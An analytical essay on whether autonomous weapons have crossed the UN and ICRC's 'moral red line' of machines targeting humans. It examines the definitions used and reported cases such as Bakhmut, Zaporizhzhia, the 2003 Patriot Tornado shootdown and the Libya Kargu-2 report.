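# Have machines already begun to target people? The claim that the autonomous weapons "moral red line" has been crossed

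## The joint appeal of August 2026 and the line it names

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Navies have long relied on such systems to shoot down incoming missiles. Autonomous functions are becoming cheaper and easier to add to other weapons, and governments have discussed limits since 2014, mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. By August 2026 they had not begun to negotiate binding rules.

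The debate is sharpest over weapons that pick out people. On 25 August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned in a joint appeal that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They identified that line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Some experts think armies have already crossed it. Whether they are right depends partly on what happened in a few attacks and partly on what the phrase covers.

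### Two appeals, three years apart

The United Nations' *UN Geneva press briefing chaired by Alessandra Vellucci, Director, UN Information Service* (2026) contains the full text, which Vellucci read aloud. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that their basic concerns had not changed since their first appeal three years earlier, but that the risks had grown. They said weapon technology had advanced at record speed and the rules had not kept up. Advanced technologies already in use were making harm to civilians more likely, and autonomous weapons would reduce human control over force still further. Even the scientists and engineers who develop these systems had raised the alarm. Guterres and Spoljaric warned that if states failed to act, people would die and it would become harder to establish who was responsible for unlawful attacks. They asked for a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions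 and restrictions", and said the best place to agree to negotiate one was the CCW's review conference, due in Geneva that November.

The appeal names no weapon, army or attack, so a reader cannot check "dangerously close" against anything in it. The nearest thing to evidence came from Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities. In answer to a journalist, he said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target human beings, but that things were moving in that direction. The United Nations' *Autonomous weapons controls*, a video report on the same press conference, opens by mentioning "unconfirmed reports" that such drones are already in combat.

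Guterres and Spoljaric issued their first appeal in October 2023, which the ICRC published as a news release titled *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. It contains the same seven words, but most of the surrounding text is different.

| | October 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The line | "a moral line that we must not cross" | "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" |
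| Time left | "it is not too late to take action" | future generations will ask whether leaders acted while "there was still a chance to set limits" |
| Treaty | conclude negotiations by 2026 | begin negotiations now, with no end date |
| Bans | machines with "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement"; weapons whose effects nobody can predict | "clear prohibitions", not spelled out |
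| Limits on other autonomous weapons | where, when and for how long armies use them, against what targets and with how much force; human supervision and the ability to switch them off | "restrictions", not spelled out |

The first row matters most here. The sentence about the line changed from a rule in 2023, which no event could have shown to be false, to a factual claim by 2026 about how close the world was to crossing it. If a machine had already targeted a person on its own, "dangerously close" was wrong when Vellucci read it out.

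The deadline had also slipped. In 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric wanted a treaty finished by 2026, but in August 2026 they were asking states to start work on one. The newer appeal is more urgent but less detailed. It doesn't define an autonomous weapon or list what to ban. Those details are in the 2023 appeal and the ICRC's legal papers.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

At the press conference, Gisel gave the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons: weapons that, "once activated, select and engage targets without further human interventions". He added that such weapons already exist and that a weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous. A heat sensor and a simple rule for when to fire would be enough. A drone with many AI features is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot chooses what it hits.

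The US military uses almost the same test. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The first version, from 2012, had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human", but also that the new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still quotes the old wording as if it were current.

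The Pentagon issued the current text of the directive on 25 January 2023, cancelling the 2012 version. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, it gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a hurried rewrite would affect testing and human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and there was no sign of a published replacement by early December 2026, so the January 2023 text probably still applies.

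The word "can" in the US definition matters for the red line. The Pentagon classes a weapon by what it is able to do, so a drone with both a piloted mode and an autonomous mode counts as autonomous even when a pilot is flying it. Gisel similarly said that many weapons work either way and that this complicates the matter. To know whether an army has crossed the line, one needs to know which mode the weapon was in when it struck.

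The other detail is the category on the far side of the boundary, semi-autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as those meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the usual example, a "fire and forget" missile. The pilot picks out a tank and launches, and the missile then finds its own way. But the operator may also select "specific target groups", and it is not obvious how specific a group has to be. Three tanks on a road seem to qualify, but anything that happens to be moving in a wood does not seem to. A good deal of modern drone warfare falls between these two cases, so people who agree on the facts of an attack could still disagree about whether the operator or the weapon selected the target.

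There is also no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and some analysts think it is a mistake to look only at the weapon. CSIS proposes that the definition also cover the software that merges sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if the bomb itself is ordinary. Many more systems would then count as autonomous weapons. The ICRC and Pentagon definitions are narrower, and the difference matters for decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve and strike by other means.

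### In, on and out of the loop

People often classify these weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. An example would be a gun on a mast beside the fence of a military base, with a camera and software that can recognise a person.

If the software sounds an alarm and a guard has to look at the screen and press a button before the gun fires, the human is in the loop. If the gun fires by itself after ten seconds unless the guard presses a stop button, the human is on the loop. If the guard switches the gun on at dusk and goes to bed, the human is out of the loop.

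The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to the American categories: "in the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous, "on the loop" to operator-supervised, and "out of the loop" to fully autonomous. The primer contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but under the directive they are a type of autonomous weapon. The passage that DefenseScoop quotes expressly includes weapons that operators can override but that need no further input to attack. Under the Pentagon's definition, then, the gun with the ten-second delay is already an autonomous weapon, even though its operator can stop it.

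The loop phrases blur the distinction between choosing a target and being able to stop the attack. A pilot may be unable to call back a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but a human chose the tank it was fired at. With the delayed gun, software chooses the person and the guard can veto the attack, though the veto may be of little use if ten seconds is too short to see who is standing there.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The Congressional Research Service states that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean deciding when, where and why to use the weapon well before it finds a target.

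Still, the directive also distinguishes between people and things. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The Pentagon exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles from this review, but only when they fire at "materiel targets", meaning objects. An autonomous weapon intended to kill people is not exempt, although the deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

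### What the ICRC would ban and what it would only restrict

Gisel told reporters that the ICRC wants to prohibit the most dangerous kinds of autonomous weapons and limit the rest. It proposes two bans.

One is on unpredictable autonomous weapons. In a 2023 statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the ICRC said it meant systems whose users cannot anticipate and limit the effects, as international humanitarian law (the law that limits how wars are fought and protects civilians) requires them to. It worried most about machine-learning software that writes its own rules, that nobody can explain, and that might keep changing after the weapon enters service.

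The other ban is on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those designed or used to apply force to people rather than objects. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language that would bar states from developing or using an autonomous weapon designed or employed to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern of sensor data, such as a shape or heat signature, that sets off an attack. The ICRC asked states to add this clause because the draft text then under discussion in Geneva contained nothing similar.

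The central argument is legal. Unlike tanks, soldiers can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects them from attack. It also protects civilians. These protections depend on behaviour and context, which can change in seconds. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons, once they exist, to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only as a last resort, which would be hard to ensure with a machine that fires at a human outline.

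The legal argument is about risk, so better technology could in principle weaken it. A defender of these weapons might say that software will one day recognise a raised white flag more reliably than a frightened young soldier does. In a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued more generally that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. But Guterres and Spoljaric call the line a moral one. They wrote in 2023 that humans must keep control over life-and-death decisions, an objection that would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes.

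All other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, within limits. In addition to the limits in the 2023 appeal, the ICRC wants to restrict their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it, but an autonomous weapon with the bus on its target list might strike after the army has returned it and civilians have boarded.

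The red line is much narrower than the class of autonomous weapons, and narrower than the ICRC's own list of things to prohibit. A drone that hunts tanks with software nobody understands would fall under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it would not be targeting humans. A simple, predictable gun that fires at anyone who crosses a fence would be over the line. Navies already use autonomous defensive guns on ships, but Reuters noted, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that nobody is known to have used such fully autonomous weapons against human targets. Gisel said that long-established autonomous weapons like these have caused casualties among combatants. Both statements can be true if the guns were aimed at objects and people died as a result.

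The line is less clear when a drone recognises the outline of a truck, attacks without human approval, and kills the driver. On a strict reading of the ICRC's clause, the drone is not an anti-personnel weapon because its target profile represents a truck, unless the army was really using it to hunt drivers. The appeal does not settle whether this case crosses the line, since "targeting of humans" can refer to what the sensor was looking for or to who was going to die. The first reading is narrower and fits the ICRC's treaty language better. It is also the one that lets Gisel say both that autonomous weapons have caused casualties and that there is no confirmed case of one targeting people.

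### Four questions for each case

Under both the ICRC and the Pentagon definitions, targeting is autonomous if the machine selects the specific target. A person nearly always decides something, if only the area and hour of the attack. But if a person also chose the individual to be attacked, the weapon was carrying out a human choice, however advanced its navigation.

The line concerns the targeting "of humans", so an autonomous strike on a radar or an empty vehicle does not cross it. If a strike on an object killed people inside or beside it, whether the strike crossed the line depends on what the weapon was set to look for.

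Neither definition makes a human's ability to stop an attack decisive, so a missile is not autonomous merely because nobody can recall it. But Guterres and Spoljaric asked in 2023 for "timely intervention and deactivation", and it makes a moral difference whether a supervisor watched and allowed the strike or nobody could have prevented it. An operator has no control over the weapon if the enemy has jammed the radio link, even if the manual describes a way to abort the strike.

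"Dangerously close" is a factual claim that is hard to verify. Video of a drone diving on a soldier looks much the same whether a pilot or a program was steering. A manufacturer may exaggerate what its software did, and an army may prefer not to disclose it. Gisel's answer in Geneva was about what anyone had confirmed by August 2026, and an unconfirmed attack may still have taken place.

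## Who says the line has been crossed, and who disagrees

The Los Angeles Times reported in August 2026 that some experts think armies have already crossed the red line in current wars. Others have said much the same under their own names, but the news agencies covering the joint appeal reported that nobody had confirmed this. Most of the people on both sides want new rules. They disagree about whether the rules would prevent armies from crossing the line or respond to a crossing that has already happened.

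The claim can be written as a short argument:

1. The red line is the autonomous targeting of humans by machines.
2. In at least one war, a weapon has autonomously targeted a human.
3. So somebody has crossed the red line.

The first premise is the wording of the appeal, so people can only dispute what the words mean. With the second premise, some may doubt that a reported attack happened as described, while others may accept every detail and still deny that the machine was "targeting" a human or that it acted autonomously. Better evidence could settle what happened, but not whether it counts as autonomous targeting.

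### People who say it has happened

The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the claim most directly in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), which appeared the week before the CCW's review conference. He cites two cases. In 2024, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers with no operator involved. He thinks this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people. In the second case, in July 2026, a Russian drone running on experimental AI software killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia.

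His main worry is that international law, which governs human decisions, fails to cover attacks in which software finds the victims. He therefore wants rules that do not depend on what an individual intended.

His Bakhmut case supports the second premise better than his Zaporizhzhia case. The drones at Bakhmut reportedly had instructions to destroy everything they came across, including soldiers. The drones at Zaporizhzhia were looking for fuel canisters. If the reports are right, autonomous weapons killed people in both cases, but the red line concerns targeting people, and a weapon can kill someone it was not aimed at.

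Luke Moffett (2026), who wrote a book on military AI called *Algorithms of War*, draws this distinction himself in *Faster, not wiser*. He describes the Zaporizhzhia strike as the first reported case of lethal autonomous weapons being used against civilians, but adds that the civilians were not the target. He still thinks the attackers likely committed a war crime by treating all fuel canisters as targets. This view is more hopeful about existing law than Castellanos-Jankiewicz's, because a court could judge people's decision about what the drone should look for, even if no human chose where it would strike.

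A looser version of the claim appears in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The magazine's introduction describes AI as already killing people because armies increasingly use it to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". This may well be true, but oversight is also minimal when an officer spends a few seconds approving each target that a program suggests, and under the Pentagon's definition a person has still selected the target. To show that this crosses the red line, one would have to argue that the officer's approval means so little that the software is really choosing. That argument is about decision-support systems and needs different evidence from a claim about drones with no operator.

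Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, is the most senior official to come close to saying that the line has been crossed. On 15 June 2026 he told the UN Human Rights Council that the UN had warned for many years against developing lethal autonomous weapons, and that "This reality is now upon us." But the examples from his speech in AFP's report, published by Space War as *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, concern drone warfare in general. He said, for instance, that drone strikes had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan between January and May. People can fly such drones, so the figure doesn't show who or what chose the targets. "This reality" could mean that autonomous weapons exist, that armies use them, or that armies use them to target people.

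Türk was more specific in September. He expressed strong concern about reports that fully autonomous drones were killing people in Ukraine and called for an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, according to *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (2026) from AFPBB News, AFP's Japanese service. Two weeks earlier, Guterres, the head of the same organisation, had described the world as only close to the line. The two statements are compatible, since Türk was responding to reports and did not say his office had verified them.

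### People who say it has not, or not yet

Nina Larson's AFP story on the appeal, *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026), contains the clearest opposing statement. Citing unnamed experts, she wrote that there had so far been "no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to directly target humans".

Larson's sentence is carefully qualified. "Confirmed" allows for an attack like the one at Bakhmut, which may have happened without outside verification. "Directly" excludes Zaporizhzhia, where the drones were looking for fuel. "Fully autonomous" excludes drones whose pilot picks the target and lets software finish the attack. Someone who fully believed both of Castellanos-Jankiewicz's cases could almost agree with the sentence, and would object only to how much proof Larson required for the first.

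The Associated Press's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) is less precise. It describes autonomous weapons as under development, says the two organisations "haven't confirmed use on the battlefield", and refers to a day that "may come". Read literally, this is wrong about the Red Cross, whose expert said the same day that autonomous weapons were already in use. The AP probably meant weapons that hunt people, which it calls "killer robots", and if so, it agrees with AFP.

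Joel Mathis (2026) went further in *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'*, published in The Week during the November conference. He wrote that AI-assisted drones had fought in Ukraine and Gaza but "have remained under human control". Mathis thus ruled out any exception, whereas AFP had reported only that nobody had confirmed one. His claim is harder to defend, because by then there were published accounts of two attacks in which no human was in control. Defending it would require showing that both accounts were mistaken and knowing a great deal about attacks that nobody has reported.

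Some writers fall in between. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting". She is describing a change still in progress, so her account is consistent with either a few isolated attacks without a human or none. Rebecca Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), published in The Intercept the day after the appeal, starts from the fact that armies are deploying and testing AI-guided drones in real wars. This also leaves the matter open, since software can guide a drone to a target that a person chose.

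Guterres's statements have shifted over the years, and not in one direction. The Washington Times (2021) quoted him that September as saying that autonomous weapons "can choose targets" and kill. This described what the weapons were able to do, while his claim five years later about "crossing" a line concerned what people do with them. Out of context, the 2021 statement sounds like the stronger claim.

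The timing of the appeal may explain some of its caution. Arul Louis (2026), in *UN, Red Cross heads warn autonomous weapons poised to cross*, noted that the appeal came one day after The New York Times reported the Zaporizhzhia strike. The two organisations had to agree on every word, so they had probably settled the text before the report was published. The Bakhmut story, however, had been public since June. Guterres and Spoljaric either did not believe it, did not think it was well enough established, or did not think one test crossed the line.

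### How autonomous weapons can already be in use

At the press conference on the appeal, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". He added that armies now use them in "broader environments", which increases the risk of killing civilians. His remarks could be read as an admission that the line has already been crossed, although the appeal he was presenting treated it as not yet crossed.

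His remark doesn't contradict the appeal's sentence, which was about autonomous weapons that target people. He was speaking about autonomous weapons in general, including those that only shoot down missiles.

His point about broader environments is also separate from the red line. Towns have many more civilians than the open sea around a warship, so a weapon set to attack vehicles or fuel tanks there may kill bystanders even though nobody designed it to look for people. As autonomous weapons move from the sea into towns, civilian deaths can rise even if no machine targets humans. The Zaporizhzhia strike looks like an example. As Moffett describes it, one drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people running for shelter.

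All this depends on reading "targeting" narrowly, to mean what the weapon is looking for. Anyone who finds that reading artificial will object to the appeal's phrase "dangerously close" for the same reason.

### The disputes over fact

The factual dispute is mostly about Bakhmut. The account began with one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies as a Ukrainian drone maker. New Scientist reported it in June 2026, and others repeated that report. A drone maker has a commercial reason to tell people how well drones work, though that doesn't show he made the story up. Several articles repeating his account are still only one piece of evidence.

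Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) uses the word "confirmed" loosely. It opens by reporting that a drone manufacturer "has confirmed" that autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers. Two paragraphs later it calls this, "if true", the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine killed someone on its own decision, which makes the manufacturer's statement a claim that may be false. When Gisel and AFP said that nothing was confirmed, they presumably meant checked by someone other than the manufacturer. Both sides could therefore be describing the same evidence, even though they seem to disagree.

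It is hard to say who could check the claim. The drones destroy themselves when they hit, and the people best placed to know how the software was set are those who built and launched it. The Russian side could report that its soldiers died, but probably not whether a pilot was flying. According to a later article in Small Wars Journal (2026), drones without a constant live link to a human have become fairly common in Ukraine, so a severed radio link does little to prove that a drone chose its own target. The Bakhmut test was different because the drones reportedly had full authority to select and kill their targets. Evidence of that would have to come from the mission settings or from someone who had seen them.

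Still, the lack of confirmation is weak evidence that nothing happened. The public learned of the test about two years after it took place. If an army ran a similar operation in 2025 or 2026, we might well not know yet, particularly if no company involved had a product to sell. There are also incentives to run more such operations. In a Wall Street Journal article reproduced in the blog post *AI in warfare* (2026), Oleksiy Babenko, head of the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy, compared the danger of killer robots with that of losing the war, putting the robots 50 years away and the Russians one year away. A red line drawn in Geneva is unlikely to deter people who see the choice that way.

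The appeal asserts more than the Red Cross's own expert, Gisel, did. If the Bakhmut account were accurate in every detail, the appeal's phrase "dangerously close" would be wrong, but Gisel's statement that there was no confirmed evidence would still be true.

### The disputes over meaning

The main disagreement about the Zaporizhzhia strike is over what "targeting" means. Castellanos-Jankiewicz lists the strike among the killings that make new rules urgent, and Moffett classes it as a use of killer robots against civilians. It probably does not count as targeting people under the appeal's wording, because the machine was looking for an object.

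But Guterres has not always used that wording. In July 2026, according to Larson, he condemned "machines selecting and engaging their target and taking a life" without human control and judgement. The target in that description does not have to be a person, so a drone that picks out a fuel canister by itself and kills three people nearby would fit it. The same strike could therefore be what he called morally repugnant in July without crossing the red line he described in August. He may not have intended any difference, but anyone deciding whether the world has crossed his line has to choose between the two wordings.

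Under the broader wording, the line is crossed whenever a machine chooses the target and somebody dies. Autonomous weapons aimed at objects would then have already crossed it whenever they killed combatants, which Gisel says long-established ones have done, and the events of the last two years would not be new. Those who think something important changed in Ukraine are better served by the narrow reading, even though they could not then use Zaporizhzhia as an example.

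The dispute over Bakhmut is about whether the drones used there were autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the drones, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A sceptic could reply that this describes a human decision, because somebody picked a field, expected everyone in it to die, and launched. Artillery is not considered autonomous, even though a gunner who shells the same field does not choose individual victims either.

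The comparison is fair, but it doesn't hold after launch. A shell falls where the gunner aimed it, whether or not anyone is there. The drones reportedly searched the area and hit things their software recognised, so the deaths depended on what it recognised. That is selecting targets in the sense that both the ICRC and the Pentagon use. The sceptic's best remaining argument is that "everything in this field" was a target group chosen by the operator, which would make the drones semi-autonomous under US rules. But the Pentagon requires the group to be specific, and a group that consists of whatever happens to be there is not. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the attack was autonomous and it targeted people.

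One could accept all of that and still argue that a single test is not enough to cross the line. Small Wars Journal calls the Bakhmut operation a one-off. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote of setting limits before these weapons "proliferated beyond control", so perhaps they fear widespread use. But people do not usually talk about red lines in that way. If a government called the use of poison gas a red line, and an army then used gas once, few would describe the world as "close" to crossing it. A single use might matter less than a hundred and be easier to reverse, but it would still cross the line. A defender of the appeal would have a stronger case doubting that the Bakhmut attack happened as Kokhanovskyy described it than arguing that it was too small to count.

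## Older weapons that choose their own targets, and the Libya report of 2021

If one attack is enough to cross the red line, armies may have first crossed it long before the war in Ukraine. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when somebody steps on it. Whoever buried it did not choose that person and may have left the area years before. The mine therefore fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and its target is a human being. On this view, armies had already been crossing the line for decades when Guterres and Spoljaric gave their warning in 2026.

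The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts part of this. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper aimed at governments before the November conference, calls autonomous weapons "already a reality". The examples in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) include mines, automatic guns on warships, systems that protect tanks from incoming rockets, and some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. Whether any of these crosses the moral red line depends on what sets it off.

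### What sets each weapon off

A mine has the simplest sensor, such as a plate that gives way under a certain weight or a wire that a foot pulls. The weight or the tug is the whole target profile, so a mine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. An anti-vehicle mine usually needs a much heavier load, so a person can often walk over one safely. Some mines are not autonomous, because a soldier watches the road and sets them off by hand.

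A warship's close-in gun is built to hit missiles and other projectiles. Its radar tracks objects near the ship, and if its computer finds one moving as an incoming missile would, the gun fires at it. Navies let the gun fire without waiting for a human order because the missile may be only seconds away. The ICRC notes that a crew member normally supervises these guns and can cancel an attack.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s, searches for its own targets. Rešlová's teaching case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article by James Vincent of The Verge that explains how it works. Troops launch it from the ground towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It can circle there for up to nine hours, which is useful because crews often switch their radars off to hide them. When it detects a signal from an air-defence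 radar, it dives on the radar without needing anyone's approval. The Harpy would be well over a red line based on autonomy alone, but its target profile is a radar signal, which people don't emit. Soldiers beside the radar may still die, as the driver may when a drone attacks a truck.

The ICRC (2021) reported that armed sentry guns at certain borders and military bases already picked out human targets by themselves, but that, as far as it knew, an operator still had to authorise each shot. Only this authorisation keeps the guns from crossing the red line. The ICRC added that companies had offered versions that did not need it.

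A Patriot battery, which the US Army uses against aircraft and missiles, can work either way. Its computer classifies whatever the radar detects by flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an electronic identification signal. In automatic mode, the battery launches at anything classified as a threat unless the crew intervenes. In the other mode, the crew has to fire. A classification mistake can kill people in both modes.

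### The Tornado over Kuwait

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. It instantly killed the pilot and navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The official summary of the inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), places the incident in Kuwait, though other accounts often place it in Iraq.

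The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar, as the Harpy does, but fly much faster, and the crew were sitting beside a radar. The system sent out its identification signal and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

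The Tornado had not replied because its identification equipment had failed, probably through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Another cause was the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types available worldwide and were so broad that a jet descending towards an airfield met them. The Ministry of Defence inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

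The American account put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the aircraft's fault alongside the Patriot's criteria and rules (Caplin, 2004).

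The word "autonomous" in the inquiry has probably misled people. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation of the battery as a contributory cause, and FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the system was "operating in autonomous mode". The word meant that the crew were working on their own, and had nothing to do with automatic firing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

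The Tornado is therefore a poor example of a machine killing by itself, since people decided to fire. But nearly everything they knew about the target came from the software, and the software was wrong. They had a minute to act, which was too short to find out that the supposed missile was an aircraft. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how a Patriot also misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile in the same campaign and shot it down, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Keeping a human in the loop did not save Main and Williams, so the phrase alone is weak reassurance about newer weapons.

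Even if the battery had fired automatically, its target would have been an object it had classified as a missile. At least on the narrow reading of the red line, the attack that killed the two men would then have been autonomous but would not have targeted humans.

### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

Of the weapons described so far, only the mine and the sentry gun target people. The Kargu-2, a small Turkish four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes, may also do so. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself with a camera and image recognition. According to the article that Rešlová reprints, the manufacturer, STM, has advertised that the drone's software can respond to targets including a "vehicle, person etc."

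In 2020 the drone was in Libya, where the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, with Turkish help, was driving back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The claim that a machine had hunted people there comes from a March 2021 report by a group of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council. It takes up a few sentences of the 548-page report.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged". It listed the attackers as remotely piloted combat drones "or" autonomous weapons like the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions. The Panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It added that the retreating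 units suffered "continual harassment" from both the remotely piloted drones and the autonomous weapons.

The Panel did not write that a Kargu-2 chased and killed a soldier with nobody in control, though its strong language can easily give that impression.

The Panel attributed no death to the Kargu-2. The phrase "significant casualties" appears once in the two paragraphs and refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, the Russian-made vehicles that protected Haftar's troops. Vincent's article, otherwise one of the more careful ones, applies the phrase to Haftar's forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the US military academy at West Point, noted soon afterwards that the Panel had not said for certain that the systems killed anyone.

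The Panel also did not say that the autonomous mode was on during any particular attack, and a weapon that can attack without a data link may still have one. The word "or" leaves open which drones did the hunting, and pilots fly the larger Turkish combat drones by remote control. The Panel did not say whether the Kargu-2s targeted vehicles or people. It mentioned both convoys and troops, but a drone that recognised only trucks could have taken part in everything the Panel described.

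The date and place are missing too. Vincent put the attack in March 2020, presumably because the government's offensive began on the 27th. But the Panel identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May, according to its table of weapons sent to Libya in breach of the embargo. The drone could have arrived earlier, but the table doesn't support a strike in March. The same table lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April. If anyone launched it, it may have been the more clearly autonomous of the two weapons, but newspapers covered it far less, presumably because it looks for radars rather than people.

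The Panel's sources are hard to judge. The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. A note early in the account of the fighting, which may cover all of it, lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published analyses, the Panel's own work and social media commentary. The Panel's job was to establish who had sent weapons to Libya, so it had to show that the Kargu-2 was there but did not need to know what software was running when one exploded.

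Press coverage supplied details missing from the Panel's report. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes Kargu-2s striking a column of retreating troops, though the Panel described no specific column or strike.

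### The denials and what they leave open

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously and stressed that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also reported the company's denial. İsmail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey could technically give the drone the ability to attack autonomously, but said the armed forces' clear procedure for issuing the final order rules out such an attack.

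The most useful account comes from unnamed Turkish military sources cited in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021). They confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, but said it flew itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike.

All of these people had reasons to deny the story, but the military sources did not deny everything. They admitted that the drones had been used in a country under an arms embargo, which was awkward for Turkey. Their account is also specific enough to be proved wrong. If the drones needed an operator at the end of the flight, they needed a working link, but the Panel said they had been programmed to attack without one.

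The other denials could be true without contradicting the Panel. Pressing a button might mean picking out a truck on a screen, or launching the drone towards a road and letting it search. Demir's assurance was about the Turkish armed forces' procedures, and the Panel did not say whether Turkish or Libyan personnel had launched the drones.

Both sides may also be partly right. An operator could have chosen a target on the screen, and the drone could have finished the attack after losing the signal. That would be "fire and forget", like a missile whose pilot has picked out a tank. But the Panel's phrase also includes "find", which suggests that the drone looked for its target after launch. Much of the case that a drone chose its own target in Libya depends on that word, and the Panel did not explain what evidence it had for it.

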